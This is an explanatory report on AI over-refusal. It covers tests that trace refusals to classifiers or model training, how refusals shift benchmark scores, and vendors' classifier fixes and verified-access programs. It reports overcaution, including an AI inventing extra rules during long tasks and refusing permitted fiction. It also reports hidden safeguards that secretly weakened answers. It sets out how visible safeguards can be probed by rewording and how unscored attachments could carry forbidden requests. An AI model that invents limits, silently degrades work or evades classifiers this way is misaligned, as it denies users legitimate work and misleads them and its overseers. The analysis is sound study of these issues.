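A different model in the log can mean that a classifier flagged something, but Claude Code can also switch models when the first one is overloaded, if the user has set this up. According to Anthropic, an overload switch lasts for one turn, whereas the session stays on the new model after a classifier fallback.

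### A diagnostic procedure

People without access to a developer's logs can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. They need to repeat each test, because some refusals are partly random. If a model refuses a request 30% of the time, a single retry will succeed 70% of the time regardless of what the user changed. Ten successes in a row would be much better evidence that the change helped, since the chance of that happening anyway is

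0.7^10 = 2.8%.

| Test and result | Layer it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request: always refused | A classifier, a fixed filter or a strongly learned refusal | An account restriction, or flagged text earlier in the conversation |
| Repeat the request: sometimes refused | The model's own variable choice of words | A score near a classifier's threshold, or servers running different software |
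| Start a new conversation: accepted | Earlier text that the model or a classifier was rereading | Chance, or a change to the system in the meantime |
| Start a new conversation: still refused | The request itself, or text that the application adds every time | An account restriction |
| Remove tools and memory: accepted | The added text | Chance, or a model that interprets the request differently without its instructions |
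| Remove tools and memory: still refused | The request itself | A system prompt or directory names that the user can't remove |
| Change one word: accepted | A learned refusal trigger or a fixed filter | A real change in meaning, or a classifier score that falls just below the threshold |
| Change one word: still refused | The subject of the request | Another alarming word, or a cause outside the request |
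| Try the previous model: accepted | The new model or its classifiers | A different system prompt for each model |
| Try the previous model: still refused | A shared layer, such as added text or a fixed filter | The same learned refusal in both models |
| Call the API directly: accepted | The application's system prompt, tools or filters | Different safeguards on the API |
| Call the API directly: refused with a named category | A classifier | Account checks that make the safeguards stricter |
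| Call the API directly: refused in ordinary text | The model's training | A system prompt that the customer copied from the application |

The tester first repeats the same request to see how much the results vary when nothing changes. Calling the API directly is often the most informative test, but it both reveals the refusal code and removes the text the application adds. The tester can separate these effects by adding the system prompt and tools back one by one.

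Repeated testing can also change the result. If the requests look risky, OpenAI's account checks may put the tenth attempt through a stricter system than the first.

The timing of a refusal can also help identify its cause. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, tested Fable 5.1 on several biology benchmarks. On most of them, more than half of the refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. By then it had typically written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these refusals, it had opened a .h5ad file, a common format for single-cell data. The original request had already passed the classifier, so something in the data or in the model's own analysis probably triggered the block. Changing a word in the request would probably not have helped.

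### A story idea that Claude refused once

Android Authority's *I used to love Claude*, published on July 11, 2026, describes a refusal that these tests make easier to examine. The writer wanted help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude refused, saying it was uncomfortable presenting as fact something that would affect a real religion. The writer replied that the story was fiction and that the texts might turn out to be forged, but Claude refused again. When the writer entered the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, it developed the story without objecting.

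A fixed filter would have blocked the prompts both times and returned an error instead of an argument about religion. A safety classifier is also an unlikely cause, because Sonnet 5 isn't on Anthropic's list of models whose classifiers return refusals, and a story about religion has little to do with cybersecurity or biology.

Both results are easier to explain if the model's decision varies between attempts. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so if "I can't" and "Sure" are both likely openings, the same request can get either answer. Once Claude had refused, its refusal became part of the conversation and probably made another refusal more likely. That would explain why the writer's clarifications didn't help but starting a new conversation did.

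The two attempts don't prove this. Even with the same prompts, Claude's earlier replies may have differed between the conversations, and so may the notes in its memory, if the writer had that feature on. Anthropic could also have changed the system prompt between the attempts or sent the two conversations to different servers. Two attempts are also too few to estimate well how often Claude would refuse this story. With one refusal in two, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 1.3% to 98.7%.

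A better test would send the refused message in ten new conversations with memory off and retry it ten times in the original conversation. A mix of refusals and answers in both sets would point to random variation. If Claude refused only in the original conversation, the earlier text there would be the more likely cause.

The writer suspects that Anthropic tightened its safeguards after the government acted against Fable 5. But the writer met the most resistance from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, and the least from Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which doesn't fit well with a tightening across all models. The writer later tested Claude's limits deliberately in about half a dozen chats, and only one met real resistance. These are one person's impressions and probably depend on the subject. Programmers had complained about Opus 4.7 in April, but mainly over code.

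The same article describes another refusal with a different cause. The writer asked Fable 5 about the biology of an imaginary alien, and the system immediately switched to Opus 4.8, which suggests that the biology classifier triggered the switch. Opus 4.8 then answered only a much narrower version of the question, and the narrowing apparently came from the model itself. Fixing the classifier would have prevented the switch, but Fable 5 might still have narrowed the answer.

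### How refusals affect benchmark scores

Outside evaluators measure refusals more systematically by giving a model hundreds of fixed tasks and checking every result. They also have to decide how to score refusals. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before its release, let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5's safeguards blocked. This happened on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. Fable 5 came first with 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

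Part of that 53% belongs to Opus 4.8. If it answered the blocked questions correctly at its usual rate of about 46%, it contributed

0.09 × 46 = 4.1 points.

With refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 would then have scored about 49% and still come first. If Opus 4.8 got every blocked question right, Fable 5's score would fall to 44%, below Opus 4.8's own.

The choice made a much larger difference in tests by Vals AI, another evaluator. The Fable 5 figures below come from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, and the Fable 5.1 figures from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

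| Model and test | Refused tasks go to a fallback model | Refused tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on a command line) | 85.02% | 79.03% |

Fable 5's science score fell sharply but its overall score barely changed, so a customer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the problem. On Terminal-Bench, a fallback model helped with 23 of 267 tasks. The drop of 5.99 points corresponds to 16 tasks, so 16 of the 23 succeeded and the other seven failed anyway.

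Some evaluators leave the refused tasks out. Tessl, which sells tools for programming with AI, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both completed. Fable 5 led by 92.9 to 92.0, but it had refused another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished. If those 26 count as zero, Fable 5's average falls to

92.9 × 917 / 943 = 90.3.

Opus 4.8 would then be ahead, assuming it did about as well on the 26 tasks as on the rest.

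Scores with fallback are the best guide for people who use Claude's own applications, where fallback is on by default. For API customers who haven't set up fallback, the best guide is scores that count refusals as failures. Scores that leave out refused tasks can show how well the model does the work it accepts, but they overstate its usefulness to people whose work it often refuses.

Benchmark scores can also help trace the effects of a change in the safeguards. When Fable 5 returned in July with an additional cyber classifier, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported a score of 54.8% on its software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Nearly all of the loss was in tasks that required diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on tasks that involved connecting software systems fell by only 2 points.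 The model did almost as well as before on a separate test of professional office work, solving 243 of 480 tasks compared with 246 earlier.

Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which fits Anthropic's warning about more false alarms in coding and debugging. But a change in the model or the serving software could also lower the score. The usage records would allow a direct check. If the classifier caused the whole drop, Fable 5 should do as well as it did in June on the tasks it completed without Opus 4.8.

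## How developers correct over-refusal after launch

Once a developer has traced a set of refusals to one layer of the system, it can usually choose between a quick fix and a thorough one. If the model itself learned the refusal, the thorough fix is to retrain it. A separate classifier is easier to replace. The best-documented correction to a classifier is Anthropic's August 2026 update to the biology classifier on Fable 5.

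### The August 2026 biology update

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, so Anthropic had to teach the classifier which parts of biology to let through. Anthropic describes five steps in this process.

1. It rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution and set out the harmless uses in detail.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. It produced new training data from the new rules.
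4. It retrained the classifier on those data.
5. It checked that the new classifier still reacted to harmful requests and to dual-use research.

The rules come first because the training data are generated from them. If the constitution mentions "education" only in general terms, the model that writes the examples may produce many questions about cells and none about how to read a blood test. The classifier may then be unreliable on questions about blood tests. A doctor reading the draft can quickly notice the gap, which is probably why Anthropic consulted experts before it generated any data.

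After the update, Anthropic expected Fable 5 to fall back to Opus 5 far less often on questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and to give healthcare professionals more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic kept a safety margin and wrote that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

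The public account is least detailed on the last step. Anthropic reports that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for dangerous content, but gives no catch rate before or after the change.

### Why 85% fewer fallbacks is not an 85% lower false-positive rate

In Anthropic's own testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. That figure includes fallbacks on requests Anthropic wants to block, so it doesn't measure the change in the false-positive rate, which counts only harmless requests.

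Suppose users send 900 harmless biology questions and 100 dual-use ones, and the launch classifier blocks all 1,000. An 85% reduction in blocks would leave 150. The false-positive rate would depend on how many of those 150 questions are harmless.

| After the update | Dual-use requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier still catches every dual-use request | 100 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 5.6% |
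| The classifier now misses 40 dual-use requests | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% |

The false-positive rate started at 100%, so it fell by 94% in the first case and 90% in the second. As long as the classifier still catches most dual-use requests, the 85% figure understates the improvement for harmless questions overall.

It can still overstate the improvement for a particular group. If the 50 harmless questions still blocked in the first case all come from students in a university virology course, those students may have noticed no change.

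Developers can reduce fallbacks without retraining a classifier by raising its threshold, but this lets more harmful requests through. A large drop in fallbacks therefore doesn't show that the classifier has become more accurate. Anthropic says its new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. That is plausible given the work it describes, but outsiders would need to know what share of harmful requests the classifier catches to confirm it.

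Anthropic later used the same number for a different measure. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September launch post for the next model, says the biology safeguards "fire 85% less often" for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This is much closer to a false-positive rate, but it covers only the easy questions. The two claims are only roughly consistent. If the safeguards in the invented example had blocked 85% fewer harmless requests and the same 100 dual-use ones, 235 blocks would remain, a reduction of 76.5%, not 85%. Either dual-use requests were a tiny share of all biology fallbacks, or Anthropic worded one of the claims loosely.

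The number of fallbacks users see also depends on what they ask. A doctor who gave up on Fable 5 in June and came back in August would have added new biology requests, some of which would have triggered the classifier.

### Cyber safeguards in September and November

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the policy as well as the classifier. It began allowing requests to find software vulnerabilities, but it still sends requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for flaws to its Opus models. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards.

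Anthropic also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, and acknowledges that part of the reduction comes from allowing vulnerability discovery. Allowing these requests removes blocks without making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic doesn't publish how much of the reduction came from this policy change, but if 30 of every 100 earlier interventions were on requests to find vulnerabilities, the new policy alone would account for half of the 60 that disappeared. The baseline also matters, because the "previous safeguards" presumably included the classifier added in July, which had raised the number of false positives.

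Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Fable 5.2 followed in November with about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If those were the only two kinds of block, the three figures imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity, since

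0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

That would make cybersecurity the larger remaining source of interruptions, at least in the products Anthropic tested. Anthropic also says the safeguards are as robust as before.

Fable 5.2 still hands some harmless requests to Opus 4.8. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that this happened when an independent evaluator asked for a plan to harden an application against attack, which is defensive work. Le Goff points out that users can't tell from the 55% reduction in false positives how likely their own requests are to be blocked. Most biology research also remains blocked.

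### Faster repairs

Anthropic's retrained biology classifier came just over eight weeks after the launch of Fable 5. Developers have quicker options, but each suits a different kind of refusal. The times below are rough estimates, except those for retraining and the system prompt, which come from Anthropic's repairs.

| Repair | What it fixes | Time to ship | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the blocking threshold | Harmless requests that score just above the old threshold | Hours, plus testing | Harmful requests with similar scores also get through |
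| Edit the system prompt | Refusals that an instruction causes | Days | The model's other behaviour changes too |
| Use fallback in place of a block | The interruption, but not the false positive | Days | The user gets a weaker answer |
| Score less of the input | Refusals caused by text the user did not write | Days to weeks | Attackers can hide requests in the text that nobody checks |
| Retrain the classifier | Errors across a whole subject | Weeks to months | New errors appear in other subjects |

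Raising the classifier's blocking threshold is the easiest fix to ship and to reverse. It works well if harmless requests score only slightly too high. If the classifier scores a harmless question about fever at 0.95 and a dangerous question at 0.9, no threshold can allow the fever question and block the dangerous one, so the developer has to retrain the classifier. Google lets customers set some thresholds themselves through Gemini's adjustable filters.

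Editing the system prompt helps only when the model itself is declining. Developers can change a prompt quickly. The length limit that lowered Claude's coding scores was in the prompt for four days before Anthropic removed it. Rewording the malware reminder to say that it applied only to malware would have been a similarly small job. However, everyone who uses the application gets the same prompt, and a sentence that stops a mistaken refusal can also weaken a justified one. The edit also doesn't reach API customers who write their own prompts.

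When a classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, fallback gives the user an answer from another model instead of a refusal. In the launch post for Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic called an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". That is true for a biology student with textbook questions, which Opus 4.8 can answer, but less true for someone who chose Fable because Opus had already failed at the task. Fallback can also reduce the pressure on the developer to fix the classifier, because users complain less when they get some answer.

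A developer can also leave part of the input out of the classifier's score. In the invented example of the epidemiologist, ignoring the name of her disease database would lower the total from +0.2 to −1.8, and she would get her answer about fever medicine. But if the classifier ignored attachments, an attacker could put a forbidden request in a document and type "do what this says". A narrower exception, such as ignoring server names but still reading files and tool descriptions, would be much harder to exploit.

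Developers can also let the model answer first and check the conversation afterwards, as Anthropic does with the self-assessment monitor. According to Business Today, the monitor on Fable 5 catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic uses it alongside its blocking classifiers. The monitor could not safely replace those classifiers for biological weapons, where a single answer might be enough to cause harm, but it suits misuse that takes many conversations. It can also record whether Claude refused, which could help Anthropic find over-refusals that nobody reported.

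### The reversal on hidden safeguards

The fastest correction in this period concerned Fable 5's safeguards against helping to develop frontier (the most advanced) language models. The model launched with these safeguards alongside its classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Its system card disclosed the safeguards, but users received no notice when one acted on a request.

"Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model", Anthropic wrote there, in a passage quoted by Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*. Fable 5 would answer, but less well. The system card named three methods:

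- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors push the model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs, much as researchers do when they add or remove a refusal direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of weights, here to make the model less effective at certain tasks.

Some press accounts missed this difference. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the original safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the system card specifically rules this out. A log of which model answered would therefore have shown Fable 5 throughout, and a count of refusals would not have included the intervention.

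A safeguard that weakens a model's answers without the user knowing is a serious problem for researchers. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to write training code for two versions of a language model, and the safeguard weakens the code for one of them. That version learns more slowly, and the engineer concludes that its design is worse. The false result could then go into a paper or determine what the team builds next, whereas a visible refusal would only have delayed the engineer by an afternoon. Even researchers whose requests never triggered the safeguard could not rule it out as the reason for a bad result.

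The AI research newsletter Interconnects accepted Anthropic's right to run sensitive filters for cybersecurity and biology as long as users were told, and called the hidden safeguards the damaging part of the release. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow the improvement of AI by AI, it should stop using its own best model for frontier work and let everyone else use it.

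Anthropic announced on June 10, a day after the release, that it would make the safeguards visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason. The company told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

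Anthropic hid the safeguards because people can probe a visible one. Someone who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice disappears, and learn where the boundary lies. To withstand this, the developer has to widen the safeguard or spend time making it more robust. A hidden safeguard gives attackers no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives". By that reasoning, a visible safeguard shipped just as quickly would flag more harmless requests.

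The argument about probing is sound, but outsiders could not check the claim of few false positives. Users can't report an intervention they can't see, so they could not have given the kind of feedback that later helped Anthropic with its biology classifier. Most programmers are probably better off with a few more visible errors than a few hidden ones, because they can work around an error once they know about it.

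Anthropic kept the restriction. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing systems, and that it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips. It added that the safeguards "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work".

#### New accusations in November

Users accused Claude of sabotage again in late November, mostly over long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to do this, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). He attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution". During a long task, Claude may make up extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its internal work.

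If Arbus is right, neither a classifier nor a hidden safeguard caused those problems, so loosening the classifiers won't help. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to list the rules it has set for itself and delete the ones it no longer needs. Anthropic is working on a fix for future models but has given no date.

Another possible cause is that Anthropic limited Fable 5.2's gains in some AI research skills during training. In the launch post, which Breunig quotes, the company says the model is about as good as Opus 5.5 at improving language model architectures and optimising kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips. Such a limit causes no false positives, because no classifier has to recognise a forbidden request. Anthropic also can't lift it for trusted customers by changing a setting. Breunig traces much of the suspicion back to June. The suspicion is understandable, because a company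 that has once weakened answers in secret will struggle to convince people that a bad answer is only a mistake.

### Verified access for security professionals

Anthropic deliberately blocks some penetration testing work, so a more accurate classifier would still block it. For users who do such work, developers relax the safeguards after checking who they are. Anthropic does this for security work through its Cyber Verification Program, which it began alongside Opus 4.7 and expanded in October 2026 into three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Members get fewer cyber blocks on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the restricted Mythos models.

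Organisations apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* once for all their staff. They must describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections in place. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug hunters can apply as individuals, but only for Defense Access and only on a paid plan. Anthropic reviews each new organisation for Specialized Access together with the US government.

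Approval covers only work on the organisation's own code and systems. Penetration testers usually work on other organisations' systems, so a security firm that wants to test its clients' systems has to apply separately for each service. In October, Anthropic was accepting these applications only for services in which the firm's own staff operate the model and the client sees just the finished report or the repaired code. It was not yet approving scanners or other products that clients use themselves.

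Anthropic may turn down organisations whose main business isn't defence against attacks, whose identity it can't confirm, or whose legal environment could force them to share access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Privacy can also be an obstacle because the program normally requires Anthropic to keep data to look for misuse. Customers with an existing exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep it for now.

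Anthropic tells members who are still blocked to check that an administrator has given them access, that they are in the right workspace, and that the task falls within their tier. Some of the approved customers who reported blocks in April may have had one of these problems, although the program then had only one level of access.

OpenAI has a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. One user who had enrolled in it wrote on bubbles.town, in a post about applying to Anthropic's program, that the two are similar. People whose work only resembles security work, such as programmers debugging network tools, have little reason to apply to either, so they depend on better classifiers.

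### Verified access for life scientists

Anthropic introduced its Life Sciences Verification Program with Fable 5.1 in September, in partnership with the US government. The program relaxes only the biology safeguards for professional research, so a biologist who writes network software can still trigger the cyber classifier. At launch, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants, and access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as available to vetted organisations.

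OpenAI acknowledges in a help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The page describes access to less restricted services, which OpenAI offers only to select institutions with service agreements. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* says vetted organisations can apply to use OpenAI's ordinary models for legitimate biology, and must supply details about themselves and their planned uses. GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI calls its most capable model for life sciences research, is separately available in a research preview for eligible institutions.

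These conditions leave out scientists who pay for their own accounts. In the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user doing diabetes research complained that GPT-6 Astra paused for an extra check on every turn and sometimes blocked harmless requests. The thread also includes a complaint that small university labs often can't get an enterprise account for administrative or financial reasons, and that most life scientists use personal accounts. Nobody in the thread gives evidence for "most", but the application forms are for organisations, so anyone relying on a personal account does face this problem.

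Developers have reason to prefer institutions to individuals, because a university has a biosafety committee, a legal department and people who are accountable for what its staff do, while an individual customer is much harder to check. But diabetes research has little to do with biological weapons. If the forum user's requests were as harmless as described, OpenAI should be able to fix those blocks by improving its classifier, without verifying anyone.
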